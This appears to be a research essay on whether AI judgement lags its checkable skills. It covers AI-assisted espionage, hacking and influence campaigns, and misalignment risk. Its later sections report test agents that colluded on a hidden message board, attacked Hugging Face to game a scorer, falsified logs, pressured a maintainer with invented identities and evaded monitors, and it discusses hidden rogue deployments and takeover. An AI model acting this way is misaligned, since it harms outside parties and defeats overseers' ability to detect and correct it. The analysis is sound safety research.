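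Another Claude model also judged which sessions had succeeded, counting only those in which Claude clearly completed the task without correction. Staff who have learned what Claude does well may bring it more suitable problems, which would raise the success rate without any change in the model. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term. And a claim about every capability that a company can measure doesn't cover the capabilities it can't measure, which are the ones in dispute.

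Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that AI capabilities arrive together. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded a month after Anthropic's article appeared, he argues that AI's recent leaps are concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards. He says that an AI learning to run a café through trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He sees little theory of how an AI would become superhuman at skills that lack verifiable rewards.

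Ord's argument is strongest for skills beyond the human level. Predicting human text can teach a model a good deal about how people plan and judge, without any verifier. Models could therefore plausibly reach ordinary human competence in these skills, which might be enough for a dangerous plan. His point about theory also doesn't rule out superhuman skill, because if nobody knows how models would reach that level, we can't be confident that they won't.

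Ord gives another reason for delay that faster research would not remove. Some senior jobs depend on having lived through rare events, such as a business cycle, and on relationships that take years to form. He thinks a highly intelligent AI might need between six months and 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they could not learn from events that hadn't happened yet. In the example, this would add a fixed number of months to the strategy column, whatever the rates.

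Anthropic and Ord disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Anthropic accepts that the judgement separating a competent researcher from a great one might not come from larger training runs. Ord's median date for AI able to take over the world is 2038, but he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months. They differ mainly on how well past progress predicts the next step. Anthropic cites a series of skills that looked out of reach until models acquired them. Ord accepts that history but points out that nobody knows how many more layers of skill remain.

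### Progress that a pass mark hides

A skill can improve for years before anyone finds it useful. The clearest example is the test mentioned earlier, in which a researcher asked 12 models to reproduce an experiment from a safety paper. In that experiment, two programs argue about which handwritten digit a picture shows, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which sees only six before it decides who is right.

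Each model made three attempts, and the researcher checked them against 14 requirements. GPT-3.5 could set up the basic digit recogniser but got the rest wrong. GPT-4 Turbo wrote empty placeholders for the difficult parts. o1 was the first to build a real version of the debate, in one of its three attempts. Its successor, o3, got nearly everything right but made small errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models worked, including all three by GPT-5.6.

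A pass-or-fail score would have hidden this progress for about three years. METR's result for AI-designed evaluations could be hiding similar progress, because the score is zero if no design is useful, even if some are close. Staff could check by rating each design on several qualities, such as whether it measures something important and whether a model could cheat on it.

The test is weak evidence that hard-to-verify skills in general are catching up. It covers one task and 36 attempts, and the original paper came out in 2018, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. More importantly, the task turned out to be checkable, because people could write down 14 requirements and agree on whether the code met them. They may not agree on the requirements for a new research idea.

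It is hard to tell whether hard-to-verify skills are catching up because the set of tasks in that category changes. When someone finds a way to score one of these tasks, developers can train on it, and people stop thinking of it as hard to verify. The remaining tasks are the ones nobody has managed to score, so the category could appear to lag forever even as it shrinks. A fair comparison has to fix the list of tasks in advance and follow the same ones over time.

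### Comparing progress across fields

The best evidence that progress in judgement is speeding up comes from a test of experiment design. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI always wrote the code, so that better programming would not be mistaken for better judgement. The model could continue until it had used 40 hours on a high-end AI chip or 120 hours had passed.

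Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. A model that reached the expert's score with half the compute counted as having twice the taste. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The best models' taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). The recent pace is at least as fast as time horizons have grown in software or hacking.

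But Sherburn also measured progress by the models' final scores, which doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Whether progress seems to be accelerating for the same models on the same problems therefore depends on the measure used.

A model's taste, measured by the computing it saves, can double while its score barely rises. This can happen when further improvement takes much more computing. In an invented example, an expert scores 80 points after 20 hours of computing and 82 after 40. An older model needs 40 hours to score 80, so it has half the expert's taste. A newer model scores 82 in 40 hours, which matches the expert. Taste has doubled between the two models, but the score has risen by only 2.5%. For forecasts of AI research, computing saved is probably the more relevant measure, because computing power is scarce. The final score may matter more to someone who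 needs a result above a certain standard.

TasteVal also covers only the part of taste that provides feedback. Sherburn chose the problems and the scoring, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying. In ronbodkin's terms, the test is much better evidence about the kind of taste that companies can check than about the kind they can't.

Tests of professional work graded by people are less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, compared two of them on one of the group's podcasts. OpenAI's GDPval sets short assignments from a wide range of office jobs and supplies the documents needed. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, and graders decide whether the customer would have accepted the AI's work. At the time of the podcast, models were close to the top score on GDPval but far below it on the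 Remote Labor Index.

People grade both tests, so the difference between their results is not a contrast between checkable and hard-to-verify work. Most of the freelance jobs involve images or other media, and the failures were obvious even to non-experts. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, produced an unrecognisable blob. GDPval's result suggests that models can do well on work that only people can judge, as long as each task is short and self-contained. Burnham gave no past scores to show how quickly either result had changed, and he said that tests outside mathematics, science and coding had been rare. He knew of some for creative writing but did not find them very deep.

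The figures below cover similar periods where possible. They show how little the available measurements have in common.

| Skill | Who or what decides success | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks | Mostly automatic checks | Task length doubled about every 4 months | Since late 2024 |
| Hacking exercises | Automatic checks | Task length doubled every 4.7 months | Estimate from February 2026 |
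| Experiment design, by computing saved | Score on a set problem | Doubled every 3.0 months | Since December 2025 |
| Experiment design, by final score | Score on a set problem | Doubled every 14.6 months | 2023 to 2026 |
| Forecasting | Real events | From 20 points behind professionals to 1.25 | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Open-ended engineering | A Claude model | Success rose from 26% to 76% | Six months to May 2026 |
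| Next research step, where the person chose badly | A Claude model | Wins rose from 51% to 64% | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| Designing AI evaluations | METR's staff | None useful | November 2026 only |

This table doesn't show whether forecasting improved faster than hacking, because it measures forecasting in points behind professionals and hacking in doublings of task length, and there is no way to convert between the two. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects all measures of AI capability. No scale of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a gain of ten points may be a large improvement in one part of the scale and a small one in another.

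Two measures that agree may not confirm each other. Lewis notes that both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons showed an acceleration in 2024, which could have come from a flaw common to both. Which benchmarks become popular depends partly on what current models can do, since researchers tend to discard tests that are far too easy or too hard.

The table suggests that these skills are improving, since newer models did better wherever someone tested successive models. The only row with no sign of progress has no earlier result to compare against. The skills that improved fastest mostly have an outcome that a person or program can check, even when the work requires judgement. Developers may also have trained models on such work using written scoring guides or other models as judges, but outsiders can't tell how much this contributed.

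### What would settle the rate?

Comparing dates would avoid much of the problem with scales. Researchers could choose several standards of human performance, such as the work of a typical newcomer, a typical professional and a leading expert. They would then find when AI first reached each standard in a checkable skill and in a hard-to-verify one. To take another invented example, if AI matched newcomers at strategy 18 months after it matched them at coding, but the gap for professionals was only 9 months, strategy would be catching up. The standards would still have to be comparable across the two fields, but the result would be in months, the same unit as the safety margin.

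Researchers would not have to wait years for such a series, because many older models are still available. They could give the same assignments to models from 2023 onwards and have experts grade all the answers together, without knowing which model wrote each one. Grading them together would keep the experts' standards from rising as AI improved. If a newer model's research proposals beat an older model's 60% of the time, about 195 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

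Human grading on this scale is more practical than it used to be. The podcast's other guest, Tom Adamczewski, points out that paying people to mark a thousand short answers for every new model would once have been absurdly expensive. Marking adds much less to the cost of a test with a few large assignments, each of which is already expensive to run. Burnham suggests following the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two judges mark each proof against detailed guidelines and revise the guidelines during marking when contestants do something unexpected.

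Ord suspects that models have learned to avoid mistakes people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate. If he is right, a panel of experts would record progress where there was little, however many judges it had. The researchers would therefore also need to test models on decisions whose results are known.

AI companies have records of thousands of past research decisions. Many were never made public, so a model is unlikely to have seen their outcomes in training. Anthropic already uses such records to test how well models choose the next research step, but it picked moments according to whether the person had chosen well or badly. Testing models on a random sample of decisions, including large ones about which projects to fund, would show how often each generation chose better than the staff. But a company knows only how the projects it chose turned out,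 so scoring a model that preferred a rejected project would require someone to carry that project out.

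## Can human attackers supply the judgement that AI lacks?

Attackers do not have to wait for AI's judgement to improve if people can make the few decisions that need it. A person sets the aim, picks the targets and decides when a risk is worth taking. The AI does the rest, which is mostly checkable work such as finding weaknesses, writing code and sorting stolen files. In the invented example, this division of labour removed the whole delay to route B.

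Attackers could gain a lot from AI even if they still had to do part of the work themselves. By Amdahl's law, one person could do five times as much if AI did 80% of the work almost instantly, and ten times as much if it did 90%.

Long-term strategy is well suited to having human attackers supply the judgement while AI does the other work. It involves so few major decisions that developers struggle to train AI to make them, but this also means that making them takes up little of a person's time.

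### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

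Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made further decisions before the AI exploited a weakness, before it used stolen login details to go further into a network, and before it took data out. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise roughly 18 to 30 such operations at once, as long as the decisions did not all come at the same time.

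The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and does not say whether it is a share of commands, time or something else. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate may leave out planning that people did elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily check the account, because the report does not name the victims or include technical traces that other investigators could look for.

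Claude also made the operators' work harder by often overstating its findings and sometimes making up data, such as login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller when a person is supervising, because many of these errors are easy to check, for example by trying to log in with a stolen password.

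### Better documented cases from 2026

The evidence about an attack on the Mexican government is more direct, because the attacker left conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found these logs, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Gambit concluded that one person had breached nine government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

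VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists Gambit's figures. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, and AI executed 5,317 commands. Claude accounted for about 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems. The attacker wrote about one prompt for every five commands, so they seem to have steered the AI much more closely than the Chinese group did, although many prompts may not have involved a real decision.

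The logs are better evidence of how the attacker worked than of what the attacker achieved. Schneier notes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. But Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described how several other kinds of attacker had used Claude:

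- **A state:** A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and revised the tools if they had. People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.
- **Criminals:** People suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters took login data belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, and the operators often did not understand the systems they had entered.
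- **Students:** A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.
- **A lone activist:** One French speaker targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got inside at least 14.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. The company selected the most notable cases it had caught, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often such attackers succeed.

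An AI can also help an attacker even if it can't complete an attack alone. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models on a realistic company network. Seventeen broke in, but only one could carry out every stage of an attack. A skilled person could take over where the others stopped. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, but it scored the models from the network's logs instead of the models' own reports.

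### Does AI replace the attacker's own skill?

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, reached a less sweeping conclusion from prompt records that hackers had accidentally exposed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices built working malicious tools with few functions and could not improve them much. Skilled attackers built complex, capable software with the same kinds of model.

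However, limited skill does not always prevent harm. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a hacker, judged by Cisco to be a novice or intermediate programmer, who scanned 9,180 computers and collected login details and source code from 54 of them (0.6%). Despite this low success rate, an attacker who will accept any victim does not need good judgement about targets.

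The two conclusions are compatible if AI helps nearly everyone but leaves skilled attackers well ahead. Both samples were also unusual, since Anthropic chose its most striking cases and Talos saw only hackers who were careless with their records. Much of the skill that mattered in the Talos cases was technical, such as knowing how to push a model beyond a first working version. Technical skill may give attackers less of an advantage as models get better at work that is easy to check, but skill at choosing a worthwhile aim could stay valuable for longer.

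### Influence campaigns

People can also supply credibility, which AI-written text lacks on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two covert political campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians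 using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Some of the fakes spread widely. One recording forced Bolivia's government to deny that it was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact 5 on a six-step scale, on which few campaigns get more than 1 or 2 (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI rated 4, offered articles to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of these articles. The operators used AI to polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also used it to write social media comments, which attracted little attention.

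Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians used AI mainly to save work, which helped OpenAI catch them. He thought the Iranians gained more from it, because their articles sounded authentic enough for real publications. An Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write such articles a few years earlier.

Producing far more text does not guarantee more readers. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. That was roughly 90 times as many articles as the Iranian campaign placed, but most got little attention. Anthropic rated the campaign 2 on a similar six-step scale, although Anthropic stopped the operation before it could build an audience. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026)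 reports that another Russian front, which relied mostly on articles copied from elsewhere, also had limited reach.

This fits OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo's point in 2024, reported by LAist, that AI can produce the content but a campaign still needs a credible way to put it in front of people. The Russian and Iranian operators used a front organisation and real publications, much as earlier campaigns had done without AI.

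Human judgement does not make the results of persuasion easy to verify. The ratings measure reach, not whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that it remains unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion. The Russian operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their superiors may not have known what worked.

### Which attackers gain most?

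| Attacker | Judgement they already have | What AI adds | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Varies widely, often with nobody to correct mistakes | The labour of a small team | Money, access and time |
| Criminal groups | Experience of which victims will pay | More victims at once, and faster attacks | Getting paid without getting caught |
| States | Experienced planners and knowledge of their targets | Larger and faster operations | Fear of exposure and retaliation |
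| Insiders seeking power | Knowledge of their own institution and whom to trust | Work that staff might refuse to do | People who can still refuse or raise the alarm |

AI's limited judgement hinders states least, but many states could already carry out serious attacks without AI. The danger may grow most from people who have good judgement but too few skilled helpers. A small group of hackers used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries, according to Amazon researchers cited in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google had for the first time found criminals exploiting a previously unknown flaw with code it believed AI had helped write.

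None of these cases involves an insider trying to seize power, so the concern about insiders rests on reasoning. A senior official or executive may understand an institution far better than an AI does, but has traditionally needed many people to cooperate in order to seize power, any of whom could refuse or tell the public. An AI that did those people's work would weaken this protection even if it had no strategic skill.

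Attackers who lack judgement can sometimes recruit people who have it. The staff of the Russian research centre supplied local knowledge without sharing the operators' aim. A well-funded team that wanted a new biological weapon would also need specialists, since AI models still lack their judgement. Recruiting them is risky, because a specialist who works out the project's purpose can report it, and a weapons project is probably harder to disguise than political research.

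### When do weaker attackers get strong models?

Companies can restrict access to their best models and ban people who misuse them, but they cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time open-weight models take to match the best restricted ones is therefore a rough measure of how long weaker attackers must wait for similar capabilities.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On short exercises, the model performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI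 considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

If the lag stays the same, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those two models' large jump in skill. The estimate also covers only hacking.

Some attackers use closed models instead of waiting for open-weight ones. The lone activist in Anthropic's report used Claude for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. Anthropic found no hacking operations that used its strongest models, so restricting access seems to have delayed attackers at least somewhat.

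### When does the shortage of judgement still protect people?

A limit on AI judgement still helps if few of the people who want to cause harm have good judgement themselves. Suppose one in 500 of them does. If 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack, the chance that at least one has the judgement for it is about 86%, but if only 20 people want to, it is about 4%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's ability is independent of the others'. Far more people want to steal money than to kill at random, so this protection is probably stronger against mass killing than against ordinary crime.

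The limit also helps when an attack needs decisions faster than people can make them. At its busiest, the 2025 espionage operation made several requests per second, too many for anyone to review individually. People could supervise it only because most steps needed no judgement from them. One person could run at most ten operations if each needed a one-minute decision every ten minutes, but only one if it needed such a decision every minute, and the attack would stop whenever that person slept.

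Attacks that require an AI to mislead alert defenders, or to win over many people at once, might need decisions that often. But attackers can choose plans that need fewer decisions, as all the hackers described here seem to have done. An AI acting without human direction would have to make those decisions itself, so its judgement would matter much more.

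## How dangerous is an AI that excels at checkable skills but judges poorly?

An AI acting against its developers' wishes, with no human ally, would have to make its own decisions. If it were an expert at hacking and engineering but judged poorly, it would be more likely to cause serious damage without much of a plan than to take power patiently over several years. There is already some evidence of what such damage could look like, because in the summer of 2026, AI agents under test attacked real companies and people, mostly to pass the test.

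The best models of late 2026 partly fit this description. They can break into a carefully secured network within hours and complete months of programming work, but they often set poor priorities and misjudge how people will react. Nobody has shown that any of them secretly pursues its own aims, so the full profile is still hypothetical.

### Measuring an uneven profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's skills are compared with people's. For each task, they calculate:

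z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap z at 3 in either direction so that one extreme skill can't dominate. A model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its z values across all tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally bad at everything.

In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, giving an unevenness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, giving an index of 0.91. Two tasks are too few to describe a model, but the example shows why a lower index isn't necessarily safer. Gemini became less uneven because its weaker skill improved. If a dangerous AI's weaker skill were judgement, the same kind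 of improvement could lower its index while making it more dangerous.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the set of 898 hacking tasks described earlier. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead shared a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

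The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had captured it in the intended way, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool that check. The published version of ExploitGym does check this, but OpenAI's own version did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

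The agents' belief was wrong but reasonable. Their worse failure was breaking into another company over a test result, even though some of them had noted in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised. The attack shows bad judgement, even if it also shows bad aims. An AI that cares only about its score has no reason to spare Hugging Face, but the agents chose badly even by that standard, because they spent days on a large and conspicuous attack that could not raise their scores.

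Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they didn't have internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional target's. The model almost never questioned this assumption.

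Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with clearer evidence that the setting was real, the model continued until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the underlying problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

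### What can make up for weak judgement?

An AI that can fail without consequences can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly, as in the earlier example of the 20 employees.

Such an AI can also use many copies of itself. In the OpenAI incident, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts on. To get results that would help the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones this way that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

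However, the copies combined their work better than their judgement. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI adds that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another and sometimes interfered with each other's work. In a group of 500 people, somebody would probably have objected loudly or reported the plan. Copies of the same few models are more likely to share a mistake, so adding more of them doesn't provide an independent check.

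Speed reduces the need for judgement in another way, because a fast attacker does not have to stay hidden for long. The agents set up their message board on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

### What attempts, copies and speed cannot replace

Repeated attempts help much less if a failure can alert someone. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads people to shut the AI down. If the AI keeps trying until one or the other happens, then:

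chance of success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

To take invented numbers, if p is 5% and d is 10%, the AI's chance of success is at most about 34%, however many attempts it makes. If d is 50%, the limit is about 10%. An AI with good judgement could improve its chances by recognising which attempts were worth the risk.

An incident at AISI shows how opponents can interrupt such a series of attempts. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with internet access and without the usual filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code,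 the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The maintainer refused. The agent had also used an anonymity network to get around restrictions. This solved an immediate problem, but the unusual traffic set off AISI's alarm and exposed the whole attempt. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering it. By then the agents had been active for about three days, and AISI warns that in several cases they came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them.

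An AI that is bad at staying unnoticed can still succeed if the people watching it miss the signs. OpenAI's agents had given themselves away once before, in early July, when they used a shared software service so heavily that it crashed. More careful agents would have kept their traffic low. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to delete an earlier message board, but the agents had a new one within days. One team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not realise what this meant.

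AI may not stay bad at concealment for long. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined, to make it look as if they had run a different command. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the same methods could mislead a human investigator. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively among the capabilities relevant to the risk from misaligned AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning when instructed to, although it violates security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

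Hiding from inattentive staff is also easier than surviving a determined search. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without the company's permission, but probably could not make them robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

### Would an AI win by superior strategy?

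In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI would not gain a great advantage even if it overcame its weakness in strategy. Their main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict, a separate problem from the shortage of training feedback. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect the same of plans that depend on large numbers of people over many years.

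Barak and Edelman cite army test scores of Swedish men as evidence that the ability to process information is not the key to leading organisations. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If that ability were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

They also argue that people facing a hostile AI with long-term goals would have their own AI systems for short tasks, such as engineering and securing software. They compare this to a contest between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Both firms would have access to the same technical skills, so the AI-run firm would need a large advantage in strategy to win.

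The Swedish scores are weak evidence because chief executives also rely on experience and on abilities the army did not test, and companies do not always choose the best person. The point about prediction is stronger, but an AI might not need to see far ahead if it could react to surprises faster than its opponents.

Critics of the essay raised the more serious problem that people would come to depend on AI to contain other AI. If AI systems were far better than people at hacking and other short tasks, people could not check the work of the AI defenders well enough to know whether they were really protecting them. A training flaw that affected most systems could lead the defenders to join the attackers. People could then lose control even if no AI were better than they are at long-term strategy.

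The critics also described how training on short tasks could teach an AI to hide things for a long time. For example, a company might reward a coding AI for software that gets few complaints in its first hour of use, and the AI could earn the reward by deleting complaints. If the company discovered this weeks later and trained the AI to stop, the training would appear to have worked whether the AI had learned not to tamper with complaints or only to avoid tampering that the company would eventually discover.

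In the essay's defence, an AI is unlikely to hide all its tampering, and a dishonest AI harms the company that uses it, as a dishonest employee would. Companies therefore have a strong reason to look for the problem, but they may also be tempted to accept a quick fix that removes only the visible cases.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. AI can therefore help contain AI, but a monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes. In the OpenAI incident, some agents stopped working on their own task to gather access that might be useful to the group,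 which is evidence against assuming that an AI given short tasks will have only short-term aims.

### Which harms become more likely?

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why the risk grows as models improve:

- **Hidden aims:** Models that can do more reasoning without writing it down are more likely to deceive their developers without anyone noticing.
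- **Access:** Companies give more capable models more work and more freedom, with fewer human checks.
- **Power:** More capable models are better at sabotage, at escaping control and at competing with people afterwards.

Only the last of these depends much on strategic skill. Redwood Research also gives very uncertain guesses about the overall risk if a company makes no special effort to prevent it. For AI that makes AI research three times as fast, it considers the risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for full automation.

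AI systems can cause accidents and unplanned damage with little more than technical skill and access, and they already have both. Morris and colleagues call this danger the "Golem Problem", in which a system is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. Slow progress in judgement gives safety work no extra time to prevent such harms. It may even prolong the danger, because an AI with better judgement might have realised that its target was real and stopped.

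There is no clear sign that this danger is declining. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

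An AI that excels at checkable skills but judges poorly is less likely to carry out a slow takeover. Redwood Research points out that even if its developer had been completely reckless, an escaped AI would still have to outcompete humanity. It would have to avoid discovery for months or years while people adapted to what it did. Morris and colleagues also suggest that a very uneven AI may be less likely to escape control because it would still need people to fill the gaps in its skills, but they have not tested this.

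People might fill those gaps without meaning to. Some safety researchers worry that a group of agents could hide inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. The company would keep buying computers, training stronger models and handing over more of its work. The hidden agents would not need a strategy for taking over the world if they could stay unnoticed until a model with better judgement arrived, and then recruit it. OpenAI's agents did not set off the alarm until eleven days after they set up their second message board, even though they were not trying very hard to hide from people.

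This is one reason to watch a model's weakest skills as well as its strongest. AI companies' safety rules focus mainly on sudden gains in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. Morris and colleagues argue that a rise in general ability is also a warning sign, because a complex attack requires a model to combine many skills. If a model's judgement improved while its hacking scores stayed the same, hacking tests alone would not detect that a patient takeover had become more likely.

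## Is alignment research delayed more than the dangers it is meant to prevent?

Some alignment research is hardly delayed. When researchers have a test for a known fault, such as a model's tendency to deceive or flatter its users, AI agents can already find ways to reduce that fault within days. Checking whether a new, more powerful AI is safe enough to use is much harder. The ability to judge this probably lags behind the skills that would make the AI dangerous, which would shrink the safety margin even if the rest of alignment research kept up.

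### Three ways to judge research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge its quality. The table applies these kinds to both fields.

| How people judge the work | Example from capabilities research | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a number improved | Making a model better at predicting text | Making a model flatter its users less often |
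| Run experiments and interpret the results | Working out why a change to training helped | Testing whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
| Think about it and argue | Planning how to build human-level AI | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a model is safe |

People have a good record of judging experimental science, because experiments keep correcting their ideas. They also judge mathematics well, because they can check proofs. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing, without experiments or proofs to settle the question. Philosophers often still disagree after centuries, and people who rely on forecasts have to decide what to do before they can see whether the forecasts were right.

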